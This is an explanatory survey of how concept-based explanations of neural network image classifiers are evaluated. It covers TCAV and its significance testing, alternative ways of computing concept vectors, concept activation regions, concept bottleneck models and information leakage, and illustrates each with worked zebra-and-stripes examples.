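# Evaluation Criteria for Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

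## What a concept-based explanation is and what was asked of it

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of ideas that people already use. These ideas, or concepts, may be textures, object parts, genders or signs that doctors use to diagnose a disease. The explanation states how much a concept matters to an output, such as how much "striped" matters to "zebra". Researchers have proposed many ways to produce these explanations but have not agreed on how to judge them. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) criticises the field's lack of standardised metrics and benchmarks, and *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) still describes its evaluation practices as fragmented.

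### From pixels to logits

Engineers train a network to sort photographs of animals by adjusting its internal weights until its answers mostly match the labels on a set of training pictures. The weights then stay fixed. A new photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and outputs a new list. The list that a layer produces for a photograph is the photograph's activation at that layer. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole network as f = g ∘ h, where h maps the input to the activation at a chosen layer and g maps that activation to the output. Many concept methods use this split.

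The network's last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. In an invented example, a photograph gets logits of 6 for zebra, 4 for horse and 3 for okapi. The network converts these to probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The zebra logit is cleaner to explain than the zebra probability, because the probability also falls whenever the horse logit rises.

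A gradient measures how an output responds to small changes. If raising one pixel value by 0.01 raises the zebra logit from 6.000 to 6.002, the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel is about 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels. The same calculation works with a layer's activations in place of the pixels.

### From pixels to concepts

A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, marks each pixel of one image by how much it matters to the output, typically using the pixel gradient. On the zebra photograph, the map might highlight the flank. The network could be responding to the stripes, the outline of the belly or the contrast between the animal and the grass, and the map does not distinguish between these. More generally, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that pixel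 weights express only which parts of one image matter, whereas people often reason by grouping similar examples.

A concept-based explanation might be that, for 90% of zebra photographs, moving the activation a little towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which produces statements of this form. The user collects a probe dataset of examples with and without the concept. TCAV uses these to find a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activations that points from the examples without the concept towards those with it. Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class's logit changes along that direction for one input. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this sensitivity is positive, which is 0.90 in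 the zebra example.

TCAV is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains an already trained network. A concept bottleneck model instead has the explanation built in. It first predicts a list of named concepts (striped 0.9, hooves 0.8, trunk 0.0) and then predicts the class from that list alone. To train it, someone must annotate every training image with the concepts visible in it, which Aysel and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for a large dataset. Models with a built-in explanation also often perform worse than ordinary ones, according to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025).

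Researchers disagree about whether building concepts into a model guarantees a faithful explanation. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for explanation methods in general, hold that faithfulness to the model is not an issue when the same model both predicts and explains. Mollapour and colleagues disagree, because the concept values can carry hidden information about the class, so that a high value for "striped" partly encodes "zebra". Their objection seems right, since a bottleneck guarantees that the output is computed from the concept values but not that those values match their labels. Post-hoc concept methods are not always faithful to the model either, according to *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a network with concept explanations built in.

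Explanations can also be local, covering one input, or global, covering a class, a set of inputs or the whole model. If the weight from "striped" to the zebra logit in the bottleneck model is 2, Aysel and colleagues call this weight the concept's global importance for the class, and it is the same for every photograph. The concept's local importance is the weight times the concept's value in a particular photograph. This is 1.8 for a zebra seen from the side, where the value is 0.9, and 0.2 for a zebra caked in mud, where the value is 0.1. Sokol and Flach distinguish local, cohort and global explanations, and a score for all zebras would count as a cohort explanation on their scale because it covers only a subgroup of the data.

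### The four goals of TCAV

Kim and colleagues set themselves four goals, and each answers a complaint about the methods available at the time.

Accessibility means that the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. The complaint was that networks operate on pixel values and activations, which do not correspond to the concepts people think in. Kim and colleagues define an interpretation as a function from a vector space whose axes are the model's own features to one whose axes are human concepts. They expect the function to be imperfect, since it may miss part of what the model does and cannot cover every concept a person might have.

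Customization means that the user can test any concept, including one that was never a label in training. Kim and colleagues give gender as an example. With a saliency map, the user can't choose which concepts to test. Kim and colleagues imagine the maps for two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. The user can't use these maps to test how important ears were to the prediction "cat".

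The two cats also illustrate the reason for global quantification, the goal of describing a whole class or set of inputs with one number. To draw a conclusion about cats in general, a person has to inspect the maps one by one and form an impression. Local explanations can even contradict each other for two members of the same class, which Kim and colleagues believe reduces users' trust.

Plug-in readiness means that the method works on a trained model without retraining or changing it. This goal sets the method apart from models built to be interpretable. Kim and colleagues grant that such models offer simpler explanations, since the explanation is part of the model, but an owner who already has an accurate network would have to replace it with an interpretable model.

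All four goals concern what the user has to do and what the user receives. None requires the explanation to be correct, although Kim and colleagues recognize that ensuring an explanation reflects the model's internals is a challenge for any post-hoc method. They also ran a significance test and an experiment with an approximately known answer.

### What Ghorbani and colleagues added

Two years later Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, objected that customization limits TCAV to the queries a user thinks of. The possible concepts are unlimited, and people may fail to pick the right ones. Their method, ACE, is an unsupervised concept method, which finds concepts in the activations without labelled examples from a user. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, groups the segments with similar activations and gives each group a TCAV score.

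When a program picks the concepts, no person has checked them beforehand, so Ghorbani and colleagues listed three properties the concepts should have. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept mean something on its own, and mean much the same to different people. A patch of striped hide meets this requirement, but a single pixel may not. Coherency requires that examples of a concept look alike and look different from examples of other concepts. A concept has importance for a class if its presence is necessary to predict that class's members correctly.

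An evaluator should read the last property, importance, as a claim about what the network depends on, even when that conflicts with common sense. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the property with the object itself, which is necessary, and the background colour, which is not, but a network may still depend on the background. In their own results, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey.

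Ghorbani and colleagues did not claim their list was complete, and others have extended it. Yeh and colleagues point out that a TCAV score shows only whether a concept is related to the output. Several concepts may be mildly related while the decisive one has not been found, so they also ask whether a set of concepts is sufficient to recover the prediction. *FACE* (2025), which presents another method for extracting concepts automatically, adds low complexity as a criterion, on the grounds that users follow an explanation more easily when a few concepts dominate it.

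### Criteria of form and criteria of truth

An evaluator can check some of these criteria, the criteria of form, by reading a description of the method. Examples are whether it retrains the network and whether it accepts a concept that the user supplies. Sokol and Flach compare their functional requirements, which include the scope of an explanation and its relation to the model, to the checklist of an engineer choosing an algorithm for a job. Checking criteria of truth requires data, and often people as well. One such criterion is soundness, Sokol and Flach's word for how truthful an explanation is to the model, which they propose to measure by comparing the model's outputs with those of the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja call the same property faithfulness and measure it with a surrogate, a simple function meant to reproduce the model's output from the explanation alone.

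Most of the named criteria turn out to have a part of each kind.

| Criterion | What the description settles | What only measurement settles |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in readiness | Whether the method retrains or alters the network | Little |
| Customization | Whether users may bring their own concepts | Whether the examples pick out the intended concept in the activations |
| Global quantification | Whether the output is one number per class | Whether that number is fair to the members of the class |
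| Accessibility | What the user has to supply and read | Whether non-experts draw the right conclusions |
| Meaningfulness and coherency | Little | Whether people recognise the concept and agree on it |
| Importance and faithfulness | Nothing | Whether the network's output depends on the concept as stated |

### A program that returns random numbers

A hypothetical program shows why the right-hand column matters, even though it can look like an optional refinement. The program has a box for a concept, a box for a class and a button. When the user enters "striped" and "zebra" and presses the button, the program displays a random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83, without ever examining the network.

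The program meets all four goals but provides no information about the network. It is plug-in ready because it needs no retraining and doesn't change the model. It accepts any concept in any language, which makes it more customizable than TCAV. It returns a single number for the whole class, and it is accessible enough for a child to use.

Running an explanation program twice can reveal that it returns random scores, since the first answer might be 0.83 and the second 0.12. It would not expose a program that computes its score from the letters of "striped" and "zebra", because that program would return 0.83 every time. A significance test does not reliably help either. Kim and colleagues observe that even a random set of images yields a CAV, so they recompute the CAV many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. The random program would usually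 fail this test because its scores average 0.5, but a program that returns 0.83 with a little noise would pass. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, classifies comparison with random concepts as a test of fidelity, but a score can differ from chance without depending on the model at all.

A cleverer fake would look up how often the two words occur together in ordinary text. It would rate "striped" high for zebras and low for fire engines, which most people would find plausible. This fake is more dangerous because it also passes an informal check of whether the results make sense. Such checks are unreliable because, as *FACE* notes, human intuitions are often poor proxies for what a model does.

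Exposing all these programs requires changing the network and checking whether the explanation changes too. Randomising the weights should change a real method's scores, but the fake will still display 0.83. Published methods have had trouble with this test. Kim and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps from randomised networks resembled those from the trained one.

Measures of faithfulness also need to be tested. Kumar and Ahuja took an explanation that was perfect by construction, the weights of the network's own final layer, and randomised it in stages. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score after they had replaced all the concept importances with random numbers. With another, in one of its two variants, the surrogate's agreement with the network on the top class rose from 9% for the perfect explanation to 97.6% for a fully random one, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement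 would have preferred the random explanation. The surrogate's errors on the logits, however, grew enormously.

### The order of the checks

Evaluation should start with reading a method's description, because this takes little effort and may be enough to rule the method out. An owner who cannot change a working classifier should first check for plug-in readiness, then whether the method accepts the concepts in question, and then whether it gives a number for the class. A method that fails one of these checks may still suit another purpose. For example, a team that is still designing its network can do without plug-in readiness.

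Two controls are worth running before any expensive study: a random concept and a copy of the network with scrambled weights. If the scores barely change, the evaluation can stop there. Otherwise, the next step is to check whether people understand the concepts. This comes before the main test of faithfulness because that test requires each concept to have a settled meaning. If half the viewers think the "striped" examples show animal hide, even an accurate score for that direction in the activations doesn't measure what the user asked about.

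The evaluator checks faithfulness next, then tries the method on a network for which the right answer is known. This trial tests the method and the measure of faithfulness together. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so the evaluator should decide how large an error is tolerable before seeing the result. A method whose error exceeds that limit has failed as an explanation of the network, however well it did on the earlier checks.

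## How a concept activation vector is computed and turned into a score

TCAV starts from the probe dataset. For "striped", the positive examples might be photographs of shirts, awnings and fish, and the negative examples a random sample of the network's training pictures. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from a search engine, but *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60.

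### From two sets of photographs to a direction

The user picks a layer, runs all the photographs through the network and records each one's activation at that layer. One layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, outputs 100,352 numbers, so this example uses an invented layer that outputs only two. Suppose the activations of the striped photographs scatter evenly around (5, 4), and those of an equal number of random photographs around (1, 1).

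The user then fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is a straight line if the activation has two numbers, and a flat surface, or hyperplane, if it has more. In the example, the boundary passes halfway between the two centres, at right angles to the line that joins them.

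The CAV is the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. The step from (1, 1) to (5, 4) is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the CAV scaled to length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). The classifier uses these numbers as its weights and labels a photograph with activation (a, b) as striped if 0.8a + 0.6b exceeds 3.9.

Several types of classifier can separate the groups. The original code uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). An SVM places the boundary where the gap between the groups is widest. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an example belongs to the concept set, is another common choice.

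Before using the vector, the user should test the classifier on photographs that were not used to fit it. Typical accuracy is 80–95%, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). On a skin-cancer network, however, the paper's classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50–65% with random images as the negative set, where guessing would give 50%. When accuracy is this low, there is little reason to think the vector represents the concept.

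High accuracy shows that the layer carries information about stripes, but the network may not use that information to recognise zebras. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classifier's accuracy, which shows whether the network encodes a concept, from the sensitivities, which show whether the network uses that concept in its prediction.

### From a direction to a score

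In the notation f = g ∘ h, the activation of an input x is h(x), and g_k turns that activation into the logit for class k. With v for the CAV, conceptual sensitivity is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The limit is the change in the logit when the activation moves a tiny distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The expression on the right gives the same number without moving the activation. It multiplies the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation by the CAV, entry by entry, and adds the results.

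Suppose the gradient for one zebra photograph is (1, 0.5). A step of 0.01 along the CAV changes the activation by (0.008, 0.006), so the logit rises by 0.008 × 1 + 0.006 × 0.5 = 0.011. Dividing by 0.01 gives a sensitivity of 1.10. The user repeats the calculation for every input in the class, which has five in this example.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Gradient · (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity | Positive? |
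|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.16 − 0.06 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.40 + 0.24 | −0.16 | No |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.60 − 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.24 + 0.06 | 0.30 | Yes |

With X_k for the set of inputs labelled with class k, the TCAV score is

TCAV = |{x ∈ X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. This means that a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra photographs. It doesn't mean that stripes supply 80% of the logit, or that 80% of the zebras have visible stripes. A score near 0 means that such a move nearly always fails to raise the logit, and usually lowers it. The size of each sensitivity doesn't affect the score, so the 0.10 counts as much as the 1.10, although Schnoor and colleagues propose a smoothed version in which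 weak sensitivities count only partially.

The five gradients differ because the network's later layers are not linear, so the gradient depends on the activations. If no non-linear step follows the chosen layer, every input has the same gradient and the same sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the score for any single CAV is then exactly 0 or 1, and they don't run TCAV on such layers.

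### What the significance test establishes

The CAV depends on which random photographs the user drew. If a different random set had centred on (2, 0), the step to (5, 4) would have been (3, 4) and the CAV (0.6, 0.8). That vector is only 16 degrees from the original, but it raises the third sensitivity from −0.16 to 0.02 and the score from 0.8 to 1.0. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to the number of random examples, although the variance of the score may not.

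Kim and colleagues' 500 or so retrainings each use a different random set, and they apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. With n scores that have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

The test converts t into a p-value, the probability of a mean at least this far from 0.5, in either direction, if the true mean were 0.5. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value limit by the number of tests because each test adds another chance of a false positive. They divide by two, so the usual limit of 0.05 becomes 0.025. In GoogleNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had received a high score for zebras at one layer. The test removed the dotted CAVs at that layer, and "striped" was the most important concept in all the results that passed.

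Passing the test shows that the mean score is stably different from 0.5, but the difference may be small. Suppose a concept's mean score is 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between retrainings. Moving towards the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the class's examples, and few users would consider the concept important. Whether the concept passes the test depends on how many retrainings the user runs.

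| Retrainings | s / √n | t for a mean of 0.52 | p-value | Lowest mean above 0.5 that passes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.585 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.00 | 0.048 | 0.523 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 4.47 | 0.00001 | 0.510 |

The network and the concept are the same in every row. Random photographs are easy to get, so a user can make almost any deviation from 0.5 statistically significant by retraining the vector more times. An evaluator should therefore choose a minimum deviation beforehand, perhaps 0.1, and look at the mean and its spread as well as the p-value.

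The retrainings usually share one set of concept photographs, so the test does not show whether another person's striped photographs would give the same score. Dividing the 0.05 limit by two also corrects for only two tests, but a user who tries 20 concepts at 10 layers runs 200. At a limit of 0.025, about five of those would pass even if no concept had any effect. A full Bonferroni correction would lower the limit to 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025.

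Nicolson and colleagues use a later variant that replaces 0.5 as the reference point with the mean score of random CAVs, which they call the null. They train 30 CAVs for the concept, train random CAVs by separating one random set from another, and compare the two groups of scores using Welch's t-test, which tests whether two means differ without assuming that both groups vary equally. They require a p-value below 0.01.

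Random CAVs often average close to 0.5, in which case comparing the concept with them instead of with 0.5 makes little difference. But suppose random CAVs average 0.60 for some class and the concept averages 0.62, with 30 scores in each group and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. The concept passes easily when tested against 0.5, with a t of 6.6, but correctly fails when tested against the random CAVs, with a t of only 0.8. Welch's test corrects the reference point, but a difference as small as 0.02 would still pass with enough retrainings.

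### Striped against dotted

Similar concepts tend to have similar CAVs. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair. Suppose dotted photographs centre on (3, 4) in the two-number layer. The step from the original random centre is then (2, 3), which gives a dotted CAV of about (0.55, 0.83). Its cosine similarity with the striped CAV is 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. All five zebras have positive sensitivities to the dotted CAV, so "dotted" scores 1.0, higher than the 0.8 for "striped".

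A relative CAV gives a fairer comparison. The user trains the classifier to separate striped photographs from dotted ones, with no random set, which largely removes what the two concepts share. The step from the dotted centre to the striped centre is (2, 0), so the relative CAV is (1, 0). The sensitivities are 1, 0.2, −0.5, 2 and 0.3. Moving from dots towards stripes raises the logit for four of the five zebras, so the score is 0.8 in favour of stripes, even though "dotted" had the higher score on its own.

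With more than two concepts, Kim and colleagues use all the others as the negative set, for example dotted and meshed photographs together against striped ones. Many of their published results, including the zebra ones, use relative CAVs. Readers need to know whether a score is relative, because a relative score only compares the chosen concepts with each other. Stripes could score high against dots even if both lowered the zebra logit, as long as stripes lowered it less.

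### Subtracting one average from the other

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, object to using a classifier at all, because the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose the first number in a layer is stripes plus brightness and the second is brightness alone. Adding stripes to a photograph raises only the first number, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). But a classifier detects stripes best by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels the brightness. Its vector is therefore (0.71, −0.71), and moving along it both adds stripes and darkens the photograph.

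If a class's logit depends only on brightness, with a gradient of (0, 1) everywhere, its true sensitivity to stripes is 0. But the classifier's vector gives a sensitivity of −0.71 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0 and a user would conclude that stripes lower the class's logit.

PatternCAV, proposed by Pahde and colleagues, avoids this. For a concept that is either present or absent, it reduces to the average activation of the concept examples minus the average activation of the others. If both sets are equally bright on average, the brightness terms cancel and the vector is (1, 0). Wenkmann and Garreau trace the use of a difference of means to compute CAVs to work by Martin in 2019.

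Pahde and colleagues tested PatternCAV on synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a wing or beak. The other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part, and that part's score should be far from 0.5. On two of three networks, PatternCAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifier-based vectors gave scores closer to 0.5. On the third, all the methods did equally well.

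They also compared each vector with the change in activation when they added the concept to an image, and PatternCAV was closer to that change in every layer they tested. This comparison favors PatternCAV, since it is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The comparison is still reasonable for TCAV, which is meant to measure what happens when an input gains the concept.

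The difference of means can also mislead, because it picks up features that correlate with the concept. If the striped photographs are brighter than the others by 1 on average, the vector before scaling becomes (2, 1), which includes brightness. The class that depends only on brightness would then seem to depend on stripes. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. They also grant that classifiers are still better at detecting whether a concept is present in an input.

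FastCAV, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the examples, both concept and random, from the concept average. In the original example the overall average is (3, 2.5), and subtracting it from (5, 4) gives (2, 1.5), half of PatternCAV's (4, 3). Schnoor and colleagues give both formulas, which differ only by a positive factor, whatever the sizes of the sets. The TCAV score depends only on signs, so both methods always give the same score from the same examples.

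Schmalwasser and colleagues mainly contribute a faster method, FastCAV, which was on average 46.4 times as fast as an SVM and up to 63.6 times as fast. On ResNet50, one CAV took 1.1 seconds instead of 135.4, averaged over layers. At those speeds, retraining one concept at one layer 500 times would take about nine minutes instead of nearly 19 hours.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if, among other conditions, both groups of activations follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction. Real activations meet this condition only roughly. The cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors averaged 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of about 26 to 36 degrees. These angles are small for vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries, but they can still change a score. When the researchers repeated a TCAV experiment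 on ladybirds, both methods rated "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged".

FastCAV's vectors also vary less between random sets. On ResNet50, their average similarity to each other was 0.82, compared with 0.40 for the SVM's. When the vectors vary less, the scores usually do too, which makes the significance test easier to pass without making the concept any more important.

### Regions instead of directions

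A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept, however the user computes it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with four animals. If tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a network can easily tell them apart because each has its own corner. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the lions and cows. The difference of means also fails, because both groups average to (0, 0).

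Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear classifier with a kernel classifier, which classifies an activation by its closeness to known examples. The concept activation region is the part of the activation space that this classifier assigns to the concept, and it can consist of several separate patches. Because this method no longer gives a single vector to take a derivative along, they define a new score, TCAR, as the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. For example, if the activations of four out of five zebra images fall inside the region, the score is 0.8.

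Unlike the TCAV score, the TCAR score uses no gradient and does not depend on the layers after the chosen one. Even if those layers made no use of stripes, zebras would still fall inside the striped region, so "striped" would keep its high score.

In the main comparison of TCAR and TCAV, Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how well each score correlated with the proportion of a class's members that show the concept, according to human annotations. TCAR's correlations were 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, while TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. The result doesn't show that TCAR is better at finding what the network relies on, because TCAR estimates this proportion and TCAV was never meant to.

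Their evidence on the classifiers is stronger. On examples not used for fitting, the kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than the linear one, especially in the last layers. Low accuracy from a linear classifier may therefore mean either that the layer lacks the concept or that it holds the concept in several clusters. Fitting a kernel classifier to the same activations can help tell which. A linear classifier is sometimes enough. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used one for each of the five grades doctors give the disease, and these classifiers identified the grades with 90–100% accuracy.

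## Does the method work on a model as it stands?

A method that leaves the network unchanged, and so counts as plug-in ready, can still be impossible to run. An evaluator should therefore ask four questions:

- Does the method change any of the network's weights?
- Does it train a new component, and does that component affect the predictions?
- Does it need the network's activations and gradients, or only its outputs?
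- Does it work on this type of network and this type of task?

TCAV doesn't change the network's weights. It trains a linear classifier to find the CAV, but the network never uses that classifier, so its predictions stay the same. Access to the model and the model's architecture are bigger obstacles to using TCAV on an existing model.

### Access to the network's internals

TCAV needs activations and gradients, which anyone who has the network's weights can compute. A user who sends a photograph to a company's server and receives only "zebra, 84%" can't compute either. The user also can't estimate the gradient by trial and error, because that would require feeding a slightly altered activation into the middle of the network.

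Crabbé and van der Schaar's TCAR score doesn't use gradients, so it would work with a service that returned activations as well as outputs. If the service returns outputs alone, a user can only edit the photographs, for example by painting out the stripes, and see how the probabilities change.

An outside auditor may therefore be unable to use even a method that is fully plug-in ready. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for people to understand from those that a company keeps secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. TCAV addresses complexity, but only for people who already have the owner's permission to access the model.

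### Compatibility with the architecture

TCAV also needs the layers after the chosen one to have gradients, as they do in nearly all neural networks. Unsupervised concept methods are often more restrictive. Kumar and Ahuja tried seven of them on three tasks, each with a different network, and only two of the methods ran on all three tasks.

| Method | Objects (ResNet-50) | Facial attributes (MobileNetV2) | Age (vision transformer) |
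|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Ran | Ran | Ran |
| Sparse autoencoder | Ran | Ran | Ran |
| ICE, CRAFT | Ran | Ran | Need non-negative activations |
| C-SHAP | Ran | Ran | Works only for classification |
| MCD | Ran | Ran | Incompatible with the network |
| HU-MCD | Ran | Needs changes to the network | Needs changes to the network |

ICE and CRAFT fail on the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, because its activations include negative values. Both methods find concepts using non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation by adding up parts that contain no negative numbers. Such parts can add up to (5, 4) but not to (5, −4). The problem does not arise in many older image networks, which replace negative values with zero between layers.

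HU-MCD fails plug-in readiness because it requires modifications to the network. The other methods are ready for some networks but not others, so a paper's results on a ResNet-50 don't show that its method will run on the evaluator's own model. A method that runs can also give inaccurate explanations. CDISCO's explanations of the age network differed from the network's estimates by 32.6 years on average.

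### Building the concepts into the network

Concept bottleneck models are the main alternative to explaining a network after training. They fail plug-in readiness because they require changing the network and training it to predict concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to make one from an ordinary network. The developer resizes one layer so that it outputs one number per concept, then trains the network so that these numbers match the concept labels. The layers up to and including the resized one form the concept predictor, and the rest form the label predictor.

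Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. Suppose the true value of "striped" for a photograph is 1 and the concept predictor outputs 0.7.

- Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concept values. It learns from the 1 but receives the 0.7 when in use.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the label predictor to its outputs, so the label predictor learns from the 0.7.
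- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. If the label error is 0.30 and the concept error is 0.50, the total is 0.80 when λ is 1 but only 0.305 when λ is 0.01. At the lower setting, the network gains little from getting the concepts right.

The labelling that all three require adds up quickly. Koh and colleagues used a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, so radiologists had to supply about 364,000 values. Testing the same 10 concepts with TCAV would take 300 labelled X-rays, at 30 per concept, plus some random ones.

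The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depended on the task. It did not reduce accuracy in the X-ray networks, which predicted the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. Their root mean square error was 0.418 with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the standard network misclassified 17.5%, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the sequential and independent bottlenecks about 24%.

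In return, a bottleneck lets users correct the concept values the network predicts, which TCAV doesn't allow. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of these values for each X-ray with the true ones, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues also found that concepts can be hard to recover from a standard network after training. Linear classifiers trained on such a network's activations got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. This is a good reason to build a bottleneck if the aim is a network that uses the experts' concepts, but not if the aim is to audit an existing network. If the existing network represents bone spurs poorly, an accurate explanation should show this, and a newly trained bottleneck would hide it.

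### Leakage through the concept scores

The joint bird network used a λ of 0.01, yet it predicted the attributes slightly more accurately than the other bottlenecks. But high concept accuracy does not guarantee that a concept's score contains information about that concept alone. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported early evidence that the concepts in these models do not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

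An invented example shows how information can leak. A bottleneck with a single concept, "striped", has to tell zebras from tigers. Every animal is striped, so the true value is always 1 and carries no information about the species. During joint training, the network comes to output 0.8 for zebras and 0.9 for tigers. Both values count as "striped", so its concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor then uses the formula

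zebra score = 85 − 100 × striped

which gives 5 for zebras and −5 for tigers, and the network classifies every animal correctly. But a user who reads the weight of −100 would conclude that stripes are strong evidence against a zebra. If the user corrects a zebra's value from 0.8 to the true 1.0, the score drops to −15 and the network calls the animal a tiger.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's version of it and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when

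I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, if zebras and tigers are equally common, the left side is 1 bit, enough to decide between two equally likely answers, and the right side is 0 bits. Interconcept leakage is defined the same way, with another concept in place of the class. The example has this kind of leakage too, because you can also tell from the striped score whether the animal has hooves.

Leakage is harder to measure in a real network because the concept scores are continuous and mutual information has to be estimated. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose one score for each type of leakage. They found both types in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested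 their own measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used for the estimate. An evaluator can use these scores to compare models, but there is no accepted threshold for a safe amount of leakage.

A hard bottleneck rounds each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. This removes the leakage in the example, but the network can no longer tell zebras from tigers, because both score 1. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that hard bottlenecks usually perform worse. Developers can add a side channel that gives the label predictor information beyond the concepts, but the model then loses much of its interpretability.

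Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are usually incomplete. A network that lacks the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. On the bird dataset, bottlenecks that limit task leakage lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the network to predict well even after a user has set every concept to its true value, which would prevent failures like the corrected zebra.

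That answers the objection about corrections better than the one about explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, with or without leakage. But the output of a hard bottleneck with no side channel depends only on the values of the listed concepts. Such a model may predict badly, but the user can see exactly how it got from the concepts to the answer.

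### Keeping the trained layers

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) makes conversion easier. The method freezes the trained network up to a late layer and computes a CAV for each concept, using 50 pairs of images that can come from a different dataset. It scores an input by projecting its activation onto each CAV. With the striped CAV of (0.8, 0.6) from earlier, an activation of (5, 4) gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. A new linear classifier predicts the class from these scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero so that people can read the rest.

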